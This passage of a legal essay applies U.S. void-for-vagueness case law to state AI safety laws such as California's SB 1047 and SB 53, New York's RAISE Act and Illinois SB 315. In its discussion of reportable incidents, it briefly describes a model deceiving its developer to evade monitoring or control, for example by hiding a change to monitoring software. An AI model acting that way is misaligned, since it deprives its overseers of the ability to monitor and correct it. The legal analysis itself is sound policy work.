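*Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1952), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a physical risk. A federal regulation required drivers carrying explosives or inflammable goods to avoid, "so far as practicable", congested roads, crowds, tunnels and other hazards. Anyone who knowingly violated it faced a fine and imprisonment. Boyce sent three loads of carbon bisulphide, an inflammable chemical, through the Holland Tunnel between New Jersey and New York. According to the case brief *Boyce Motor Lines v. United State*, the third load exploded in the tunnel and injured about sixty people.

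The trial court dismissed the charges because it thought "so far as practicable" left guilt to conjecture. An appeal court reinstated them, and the Supreme Court agreed. It said that few words have "the precision of mathematical symbols" and legislators cannot foresee every situation, so the Constitution requires only a reasonable degree of certainty. It also thought it fair that someone who deliberately goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct should bear the risk of crossing the line.

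The regulation required a company to weigh safety against convenience, but it did not specify how much longer or more expensive a route the company had to accept for the sake of safety. The justices reduced this uncertainty by requiring the government to prove that another route was commercially practicable and appreciably safer. The government also had to prove that the company either knew about that route and deliberately chose the tunnel, or wilfully neglected to find out whether such a route existed.

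A jury in *Boyce* would have had to consider a journey that never took place, much as International Harvester had to consider a market that never existed. But the other roads in *Boyce* did exist, so a dispatcher could measure them and ask about the traffic before the truck left. The comparison suggests that a law may require people to consider an alternative they did not choose, provided they can get evidence about it.

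*Boyce* is weaker support than *Nash* for a law that punishes an honest mistake about risk, because the law in *Boyce* punished only knowing violations. A driver who had looked for a safer route and honestly failed to find one was not guilty under it.

### Alito's dissent in Johnson

By 2015, phrases such as "substantial risk" were common in American statutes. In *Johnson*, the government gave the U.S. Supreme Court a 99-page appendix listing a selection of federal and state laws whose wording resembled the residual clause. Alito warned in dissent that the decision was "a nuclear explosion" if all these laws were void.

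He thought that a law had to be very unclear before a court could strike it down, and that courts should tolerate even more vagueness in sentencing laws. Fair notice exists so that people can avoid breaking the law, and an offender awaiting sentence has already broken it. He also did not think the Court's long struggle with the clause showed that it was too vague. The justices had repeatedly disagreed about the constitutional right to confront witnesses too, and nobody concluded that the right was meaningless.

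Alito mainly argued that the justices had created the problem themselves. The residual clause did not mention an ordinary case. The Court had introduced the categorical approach in *Taylor*, a case about the word "burglary", and then extended it to a clause where it worked badly. Judges have a duty to adopt a reasonable reading of a statute that keeps it constitutional, even if another reading is slightly better. Alito thought judges could reasonably read the clause as referring to what the offender had actually done.

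He found support for this in the text, where Congress had used "element" in the clause on force but "conduct" in the residual clause. This suggested that "conduct" meant something more than the crime's legal definition. Similar phrases in other laws nearly always left the question to the judge or jury who heard the evidence. If the ordinary-case reading was as unworkable as the majority believed, Congress probably had not intended it.

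The majority's strongest textual point was that the Act counted convictions, not violent acts. Alito replied with the example of a gang member who hides a sawed-off shotgun under his coat while he looks for the rival who killed his brother. If he is caught and convicted of possessing the gun, it is natural enough to describe his conviction as one for a crime that involved dangerous conduct. Alito also answered the objection that courts would struggle to reconstruct old crimes. He said that the prosecution has the burden of proof, so gaps in the record would help the defendant, and that a jury could decide the facts if the Sixth Amendment required it.

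He also denied that the categorical approach was kinder to defendants. In his example, 10 per cent of violations of one criminal law lead to injury, as do 90 per cent of violations of another. A judge who looks only at the average will probably treat the second crime as violent and the first as not. If a hundred people are convicted under each law, the judge will spare ten people whose crimes injured someone and give longer sentences to ten whose crimes injured nobody. Injury is only a rough guide to risk, since a reckless act may happen to hurt no one, but even a judge with perfect statistics would misclassify some offenders. The example shows that the imagined case was a poor measure of how dangerous the offender was, which is presumably what Congress cared about, but it does not show that the clause was clear.

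Johnson's own conviction illustrates the alternative. Police responding to reports of drug dealing in a car park found him in a car with the shotgun and five bags of marijuana. Two people there said that he and another man had offered to sell them drugs. Alito thought a judge or jury could find a serious risk of injury in this, because a deal might have gone wrong or a rival dealer might have arrived while bystanders were nearby. None of that happened, so a jury judging real conduct would still have to imagine some of what could have followed. But it would know where Johnson was, what weapon he had and what he was doing with it.

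The majority refused to consider this reading partly because the government had not asked for it. Alito pointed out that Johnson had not asked the Court to declare the clause void either; the justices had raised that issue themselves.

### What the majority conceded

Scalia distinguished the laws in the appendix from the residual clause. He wrote that almost all of them concerned the danger of what one defendant did on one occasion. The majority did not doubt that, generally, a law could apply "a qualitative standard such as 'substantial risk' to real-world conduct". Scalia supported this with Holmes's sentence about estimating rightly, but left out the words that say the jury decides what was right.

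This passage is the main authority for defending a risk statute, because the justices who struck down the residual clause wrote it. A challenger who relies on *Johnson* has to address it. The passage was not strictly part of the ruling, since the Court was not reviewing a law about real conduct, and the phrase "as a general matter" leaves room for exceptions. But a court could not easily dismiss it as a passing remark, because the majority used it to explain why the laws in the appendix were safe.

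Later decisions have strengthened this argument. In *Dimaya*, Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that many "perfectly constitutional statutes" use terms like "substantial risk", and that the lack of a number is not a problem by itself. Lower courts also rely on *Nash v. United States*. A federal court in Pennsylvania quoted it in 2023 in *United States v. AmerisourceBergen Corporation*, a case against a drug distributor, according to Go Syfert's online list of later citations to *Nash*.

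### Kavanaugh's dissent in Davis

In *Dimaya*, Thomas argued for Alito's proposal to look at real conduct. The government still declined to adopt it, although Kagan observed that the *Johnson* dissent had supplied the argument "in prepackaged form". The government adopted it in *Davis*, where it won four votes.

Kavanaugh, writing for those four, argued that the Court had used the ordinary case in *Johnson* and *Dimaya* because those laws applied to past convictions, and section 924(c) did not. Under his reading, a jury would have to find beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendants' own conduct had created a substantial risk of force, and juries already made such findings under dozens of other laws. He also warned that the ruling would let people who had committed violent crimes with guns leave prison early.

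### Thomas and Gorsuch on the doctrine's origin

More fundamentally, Thomas doubts that courts have any power to strike down laws for vagueness. He left the question open in *Johnson*, but he argued from history that early judges only read penal laws narrowly rather than striking them down.

One of his examples was a 1790 statute that made it a capital crime for a seaman to "make a revolt" on a ship. In 1815 Justice Bushrod Washington, presiding over a trial, found so many conflicting definitions of the phrase that he refused to recommend a conviction, however strong the evidence. Eleven years later, with the statute still in force, Washington wrote an opinion for the Supreme Court that defined an attempted revolt under it and rejected the argument that the lack of a statutory definition prevented a conviction.

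According to Thomas, the Court did not use due process to strike down a law as vague until *International Harvester* in 1914. He found the timing suspicious because the Court was then also striking down economic regulations under a theory now called substantive due process. That theory protects some freedoms from legislation, however fair the procedures are. Its best-known example, *Lochner v. New York* (1905), is now widely discredited. Thomas argued that vagueness rulings followed the Court's changing use of this theory. They first helped businesses defeat laws on prices and wages. After the Court turned away from economic rights in the late 1930s, challenges to commercial rules mostly failed, as Boyce's did. Later the doctrine helped defeat abortion regulations, and the first draft of *Roe v. Wade* relied on it. Thomas worried that the test for vagueness was itself vague, so judges could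 use it against laws they disliked.

In *Dimaya* he added that the old rule and the new one differ in practice. Lenity is a way of reading statutes, so a state can abolish it, as Arizona appears to have done, but a state cannot abolish a constitutional rule.

Gorsuch's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dimaya* decision was the first full reply from a member of the Court. He argued that due process guaranteed at least the customary procedures of English common law, including fair notice. An indictment had to state the charge precisely, and a civil writ could fail if it did not specify what the defendant had to answer.

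Gorsuch argued that judges had applied the same requirement to statutes. The English jurist William Blackstone described a law that imposed the death penalty for stealing "sheep, or other cattle", when "cattle" covered many more animals than it does now. The judges could have read the word narrowly, but they gave it no effect. Parliament then passed a law that listed bulls, cows, oxen and other animals by name. In *The Enterprise* (1810), an American judge found the rules on when ships could enter port during an embargo so unclear that he preferred to pass over them as "unintelligible and useless". Gorsuch also cited the 1815 revolt trial. He said these judges were often declaring the law void, whatever they called it.

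Gorsuch rejected the comparison with *Lochner* because the vagueness doctrine is procedural. The doctrine lets a legislature pursue any goal it likes, but requires it to say clearly what people have to do. He also thought that other constitutional rights depended on clear laws. For instance, a defendant can't choose useful witnesses if he can't tell what he is supposed to have done.

Some of the history supports Gorsuch, because refusing to give a word any effect goes further than reading it narrowly. But the later opinion on ship revolts supports Thomas, because it shows that a law stayed on the books after a judge refused to apply it in one case. Their examples have little to do with degrees of danger. "Cattle" and "revolt" caused trouble because they could mean too many things, whereas under the common law of homicide, juries were expected to decide how dangerous an act had been. Gorsuch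 complained that the clause in *Dimaya* did not draw on an established body of law or even on common experience. A law that depends on how dangerous a particular act was can usually draw on both.

### Which disputes affect other risk laws

Much of the disagreement in these cases concerns only residual clauses. The justices argued about whether "conduct" and "offense" meant a type of crime or a particular one, and whether courts should abandon the categorical approach to save a statute. Neither dispute would arise under an AI law that clearly applied to what a particular developer actually did. Alito's example of the two crimes would matter only if the law judged one company's model by the average danger of similar models.

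Thomas's objection affects every risk standard. If a majority accepted it, companies could no longer ask courts to strike down an AI law as vague under due process, and would have to ask them to read its penalties narrowly instead. *Nash* also applies generally because its answer to the complaint about honest misjudgement does not depend on the type of crime.

The *Johnson* concession does not protect every law that concerns real conduct. The law must also give a jury some standard for judging that conduct. The grocers in *L. Cohen Grocery* charged real prices and the people in *Coates* stood on a real sidewalk, yet the Court struck down both laws. Scalia relied on both decisions in *Johnson*, the same opinion in which he made the concession. Common experience supplies much of the standard for judging dangerous driving, but much less of one for judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never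 happened.

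## What AI safety laws ask developers to judge, and why critics call them vague

Legislators have tried two kinds of law to address the risk of an AI catastrophe. A release ban forbids a company from releasing a model that is too dangerous. A disclosure law leaves that decision to the company but makes it publish its safety plans and risk assessments. The legislatures of California and New York passed release bans, but California's governor vetoed one and New York repealed the other. California, New York and Illinois now have disclosure laws. The difference matters for vagueness because a company can break a release ban just by underestimating a risk, but it can usually comply with a disclosure law even if its estimate is wrong.

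### The release ban in California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It would also have covered some models that developers had adapted from these at a cost above $10 million. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

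SB 1047 listed three specific critical harms. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that caused mass casualties. The second was cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The third was the same level of harm caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill then added "other grave harms" of "comparable severity". This resembles the residual clause in *Johnson*, which also made judges compare a crime with a list of examples. But SB 1047's list was more consistent, and the comparison concerned how bad a harm was, not how likely. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass".

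To obey the ban, a developer had to forecast what other people would do with its model, including copies they had modified. It then had to decide whether the resulting risk was unreasonable, and the bill set no numerical threshold for that.

The ban depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed and did not mention how careful the developer had been. Other parts of the bill required "reasonable care", for example in choosing safeguards, and listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in judging it: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Read literally, the ban would have applied to a developer that tested its model thoroughly and honestly concluded that the risk was small, if a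 court later decided that the risk had been large. A court might have avoided this result by treating any risk that remained after reasonable care as reasonable, but the wording did not require it to.

California's attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil lawsuits. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". A fine before any harm therefore required a second estimate of risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation even if it met neither condition.

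### Swearing that a model is safe

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 required more of developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, describes a "positive safety determination" that developers had to consider making before training a model. To make one, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and account for changes people might make to the model after training. The developer had to certify this determination under penalty of perjury, although the model did not yet exist.

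A developer that could not make the determination had to adopt several safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down. Even with these safeguards, it could not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

By June the California Legislature had softened the test. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and the Legislature added a definition under which this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The definition gave developers some relief but did not specify how much certainty they needed.

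The June draft kept the penalty of perjury, but perjury generally requires a person to swear to something they know is untrue, so an honest but overconfident engineer would not have committed it. The draft also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other rules. The final bill required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

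### New York's release ban and its replacement

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, had a shorter release ban. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models.

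The Act's definition of harm was easier to apply than SB 1047's. It covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The Act had no catch-all for comparable harms.

It also limited a developer's responsibility for misuse. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. Read strictly, the words "probable consequence" would have excluded many of the disasters that worry supporters of such laws, since a one-in-a-thousand chance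 that a terrorist uses a model does not make that use probable in the ordinary sense.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the early bills, describes the New York ban as strict liability. Strict liability usually means that someone must pay for a harm however careful they were. The ban was narrower, because it prohibited deploying a model only if its risk was unreasonable. But the state did not have to prove that the developer knew the risk was unreasonable. It could also seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if the model had caused no harm.

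According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's new disclosure law. She and Alex Bores, the Act's sponsor in the Assembly, agreed that she would sign the original bill and the legislature would then amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the first version, including its release ban, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

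### The definition that three states share

The California law that Hochul preferred was SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property.

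The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both harm on this scale and one of these three routes, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents them as alternatives. A model that might escape its developer's control without any prospect of serious harm therefore does not pose a catastrophic risk under the statute. The definition also excludes some risks, such as those from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

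The definition makes clear how large the harm must be, but not how likely. A risk is foreseeable if someone could anticipate it and material if it is large enough to matter, and neither word gives a probability. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1,000, which a company might reasonably call immaterial. The same company might take a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people more seriously, since the expected loss is ten lives. The definition covers both disasters but doesn't indicate whether a risk becomes material at a lower probability when the disaster is larger.

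A separate Illinois bill used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which suggests a lower threshold but is no more precise. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those of California and New York. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates his signature to 6 July.

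A company can tell whether these three laws apply to it without estimating any risk. They cover developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Law | Who it covers | Harm | Likelihood words | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
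| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million and 10^26 operations to train, and of some adapted models | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage by listed routes, or comparable harms | "unreasonable risk" | No release at unreasonable risk; reasonable care; audits; incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | Attorney general |
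| New York RAISE Act, first version (repealed) | Developers with over $100 million of spending on frontier training | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, by listed routes | "unreasonable risk" | No deployment at unreasonable risk; safeguards; published protocol; incident reports within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue over $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, by listed routes | "foreseeable and material risk" | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish assessments; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
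| New York RAISE Act, final version (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; a state financial services office administers the law |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in New York's final version, plus yearly independent audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency administers the law |

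In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers that deployed a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The fines would depend on whether a developer cooperated with the programme, not on whether it estimated a risk correctly.

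### Four kinds of duty

The state laws and bills impose four main kinds of duty on developers: not to release a model if the risk is too high, to assess risks and publish the results, to follow their own published plans, and to report certain incidents. Only the release ban makes liability depend directly on a correct estimate of risk.

For example, suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that its new model will cause a catastrophe and releases it, but the attorney general's experts estimate the chance at 1 in 500. Both sides agree on what tests the developer ran and what safeguards it used. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the attorney general could sue over this disagreement alone. The court would have to decide whose estimate was better and whether that amount of risk was unreasonable.

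Under SB 53, the attorney general would need something else, such as a missing document, a false statement, a broken commitment or an unreported incident.

The duty to assess and publish leaves most choices to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for deciding that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces such risks and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

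SB 53 does not specify the thresholds. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, says the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a high tolerance for risk can therefore comply by describing its policy accurately. New York requires more detail but does not set a threshold either.

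A developer must also comply with its own framework. If it promises there that outside experts will test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons before the model is released, it breaks the law by skipping the test, even if the model is harmless. To prove a violation, the attorney general compares what the developer promised with what it did. Illinois also requires an independent audit, in which the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor must judge the developer's compliance but doesn't have to make a separate estimate of how dangerous its models are.

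Most reportable incidents involve actual injury. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model if either causes death or bodily injury.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from deploying a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as the company's ownership, address and contact details, so a developer can comply without forecasting anything.

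In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature declares that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But the findings do not impose a duty, and no later section penalizes developers for failing to take due care. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with disclosure, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

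### Where risk estimates come back

The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" still brings risk estimates into the disclosure laws in several places.

All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, but the attorney general believes the model has a foreseeable and material chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. Whether the announcement was false then depends on the size of the risk. The laws make an exception for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest developer that turned out to be wrong would be protected if it had been careful, but might not be if it had been careless. Developers can also reduce their legal risk by publishing their test results and explaining what remains uncertain, without declaring a model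 safe.

The duty to report incidents is harder to separate from risk estimates. One kind of reportable incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The incident can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. For example, a model in internal use might hide a change it has made to the company's monitoring software. One engineer might think the model found a clumsy way to finish a task, while another might see a warning of something much worse. To decide whether to report the episode, the company has to judge whether it demonstrates a material increase in a risk that the law never quantified.

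California's exception for reasonable statements does not apply here, and its 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that decides the episode isn't serious enough to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million. This is probably the part of SB 53 most open to complaints of vagueness. In New York, the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois also uses reasonable belief, which gives courts something more definite to examine because they can look at the facts the company had at the time.

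A developer that is unsure can still file a report. Filing takes staff time and may attract attention from the state, but the reports are exempt from public-records laws. Under a release ban, a cautious developer might have to withhold a product that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The reporting duty is therefore closer than a release ban to the reasonable-speed rules, under which a driver in doubt can slow down.

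Developers must also report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, so even after the harm has happened, someone has to judge whether people could have anticipated it. Read literally, this category excludes a disaster nobody could have foreseen, though such a disaster might be reportable as a loss of control.

A company's own framework can also require risk estimates. If a developer promises not to release a model that provides "significant help" to terrorists, the state can enforce that promise even though the phrase is imprecise. The company would have a weak claim that it lacked notice of a standard it wrote itself, but it could still argue that the attorney general could give the words whatever meaning suited the case. It can reduce this problem by writing clearer commitments, and SB 53 allows it to change its framework if it publishes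 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. A developer may not retaliate against a safety employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A court would assess whether the employee's belief was reasonable, so the developer could be liable even if the danger turned out not to exist.

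### The critics and the law of negligence

Opponents of these laws have often criticized them for reasons other than vagueness. In his veto message, quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Newsom objected that SB 1047 would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics thought SB 1047's shutdown requirement was technically infeasible, and that critics of SB 53 consider its requirements too burdensome.

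The California Chamber of Commerce objected in 2024 that SB 1047's standards were vague and perhaps impossible to meet. The bill's early drafts support this complaint best, because they required developers to rule out capabilities that a model might only "come close to possessing" and to add a "reasonable" safety margin of unspecified size.

The final bill was clearer, but its release ban still used "unreasonable risk" without specifying how much risk was unreasonable. The bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care but assigned them no weights. The Montana court had made the same complaint about the factors in the state's speed law. One of the bill's considerations compared a developer's safety protocol with its competitors' protocols, which the developer might be able to read only in redacted form. That comparison would also change whenever a competitor improved its protocol.

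Legislators amended SB 53 to address critics' concerns before it reached its final form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, which include narrower definitions, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

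Critics also say SB 53 covers too many kinds of risk. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it lacks the original RAISE Act's limits on responsibility, such as the requirement that harm be a probable consequence of the developer's activities. But those limits applied only when another person inflicted the harm. Their absence also matters less in a disclosure law, because developers must publish a framework based on their computing power and revenue, regardless of how small they think their risks are.

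Defenders reply that people already have to judge risks without a numerical limit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's account of SB 1047 cited existing law, including section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". That section does not specify how much risk is acceptable, yet it applies to anyone who drives a car or runs a factory. If an AI model contributes to people's deaths, their families could try to sue its developer for negligence whether or not the state has an AI safety law. On this view, SB 1047 would have made the law more definite, because it specified which harms mattered and what courts should consider when judging a developer's care.

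This is a good answer for the parts of SB 1047 that required reasonable care, but a weaker one for the release bans. A negligence claim usually follows an injury, so the jury can examine what went wrong and ask whether the defendant should have prevented it. Under a release ban, the state could sue before anything had gone wrong, and the court would have only competing forecasts as evidence. Negligence also depends on how carefully the defendant behaved, whereas the release bans depended on how much risk there was.

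Developers still face uncertain standards under a disclosure law. SB 53 leaves other legal claims intact, so a company could be sued for negligence after a disaster even if it had published every required document and followed its framework, and a jury would decide whether it had been careful enough.

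## Whether a forecast of AI catastrophe concerns a real act or an imagined one

Under a release ban, a court may have to judge a disaster that has not happened. Defenders of the ban can cite the concession in *Johnson* that a law may generally apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. Critics can answer that the only real conduct is releasing software, and that the catastrophe exists only in a forecast.

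### One release described in two ways

Suppose a company has built a model called Alder. Before releasing it, the company recruits 80 people with some scientific training and gives them a laboratory problem that anyone making a biological weapon would also have to solve. Half use Alder and half use only a search engine. Twelve of the 40 with Alder succeed, compared with eight of the other 40. The company adds filters to block dangerous questions, decides that the remaining danger is acceptable and releases the model in March. In June, although Alder has harmed nobody, the attorney general sues under a law that, like the repealed version of New York's RAISE Act, forbids release at "unreasonable risk".

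The attorney general would say the case concerns one model and one decision, made on a known date. The company has the test results in writing. Its staff can testify about who the volunteers were and how easily people get around the filters, and its lawyers can argue that a difference of four people might be chance. The court does not need to ask what developers typically do with a typical model. If Alder's filters are unusually good, the company can prove that in its defense. Samuel Johnson had no such opportunity, because the judge who classified his shotgun conviction had to ignore what he had done with the gun.

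The company would reply that releasing a model does not by itself injure anyone. For a catastrophe to happen, someone would have to want to kill a large number of people, choose Alder, get past the filters, complete the many steps Alder can't help with, and avoid the police. The attorney general cannot name such a person. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so the court cannot compare this imagined sequence with a real example.

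Small disagreements also multiply along a chain of events like this. Suppose five things have to happen, and the company gives each a 10 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. Its estimate for all five is then 1 in 100,000. If the attorney general's expert gives each a 20 per cent chance, the result is about 1 in 3,100, or 32 times higher.

*Johnson* supports only part of the company's argument. The U.S. Supreme Court said that judges applying the residual clause had to picture the criminal's behaviour and then imagine how the crime "subsequently plays out". In Alder's case, the court knows what the developer did and has to imagine only what might follow. Any law against endangering people requires courts to do this. A jury that convicts a drunk driver who got home safely has to think about a crash that never happened. If imagining the consequences made a law void, the ordinary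 endangerment laws that Scalia considered constitutional would be void too.

Jurors know a lot about drunk driving but nothing about AI catastrophes, so the question is whether a forecast still concerns real-world conduct when there is so little experience to base it on.

### Predicting what a person will do

Courts have often heard the argument that nobody can predict the future, usually from people the state considered dangerous. Jerry Jurek's life depended on a prediction about his future conduct. A Texas jury convicted him of murdering a ten-year-old girl during a kidnapping. State law then required the jury to decide, among other questions, whether there was "a probability" that he would commit violent crimes that would be a continuing threat to society. Prosecution witnesses said he had a bad reputation. His father said Jurek had always had a job since leaving school and had helped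 support the family. The jury unanimously answered yes, and the judge sentenced him to death.

In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), Jurek argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that predicting behaviour was impossible and that the question was too vague to mean anything. Justices Potter Stewart, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens replied that a prediction can be difficult without being impossible. Judges already predict behaviour when they grant bail or choose a sentence, and parole boards do so when they release prisoners. The three justices thought it essential that the jury have all the relevant information about the defendant. Justice White and two other justices agreed that the questions had "a common-sense core of meaning".

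*Jurek* helps defenders of a release ban, but it has weaknesses as a precedent. No opinion won a majority, and the case was mainly about whether the Texas death penalty was cruel and unusual punishment. Texas prosecutors' later use of the question is also discouraging. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Experts Say Texas Future Dangerousness Concept Is Based on Junk Science*, the psychiatrist James Grigson testified in 167 capital cases. Answering prosecutors' hypothetical questions, he repeatedly said that defendants he had never evaluated were certain to be violent again. The law required a prediction about a real person, but Grigson's evidence was about a hypothetical one. Something similar could happen at a trial over Alder if an expert who had never tested the model described what models like it might do.

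The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schall v. Martin* (1984) concerned a prediction about a much shorter period. New York law let a judge detain a juvenile before trial after finding a "serious risk" that he might commit a crime before his next court date. Police arrested Gregory Martin, 14, for allegedly joining two others in hitting a youth on the head with a loaded gun and stealing his jacket and sneakers. The judge cited the gun, the late hour and the false address Martin had given the police as signs that nobody was supervising him. Martin spent 15 days in detention.

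Martin brought a class action, and the trial court found that even highly trained criminologists had no tool for reliably predicting which juveniles would commit violent crimes. The Supreme Court was not persuaded that this made the law vague. It held that "from a legal point of view" nothing about predicting crime was "inherently unattainable," and noted that in *Jurek* it had rejected an argument based on similar research. The statute did not have to list the factors a judge should consider, because experienced people base such predictions on many variables that are hard to write down. The Court also relied on the juvenile's right to a hearing, a lawyer and a statement of reasons.

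Marshall, dissenting, objected that a judge could detain a juvenile without finding probable cause that he had committed the original offence. A prediction that he might commit a minor misdemeanour was enough. The majority pointed out that a detained juvenile was entitled to a formal probable-cause hearing within a few days.

The phrase "from a legal point of view" distinguishes the complaint that a question is unclear from the complaint that people are bad at answering it. Whether it will rain in Sacramento a year from today is a clear question, though no forecaster can answer it reliably. Whether Martin would commit a crime before his court date was also a clear question. The residual clause was different because even a judge who knew the whole future could not have said which attempted burglary was the ordinary one.

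The question about Alder falls somewhere between these. It concerns a specific model, but the answer is a probability, and what happens later doesn't settle whether that probability was right. Alder could pose an unreasonable risk and never contribute to a catastrophe, or it could contribute to one even though the company was right that the chance was tiny.

*Jurek* and *Schall* also differ from the Alder case in who had to make the forecast. In both, the state predicted what someone in its custody would do, and nobody punished Jurek or Martin for predicting badly. Under a release ban, the developer has to make the prediction first and may pay a fine if a court disagrees. On this point, the ban's defenders must still rely on *Nash*, in which Holmes accepted that people may be punished for misjudging a matter of degree.

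### The No Fly List

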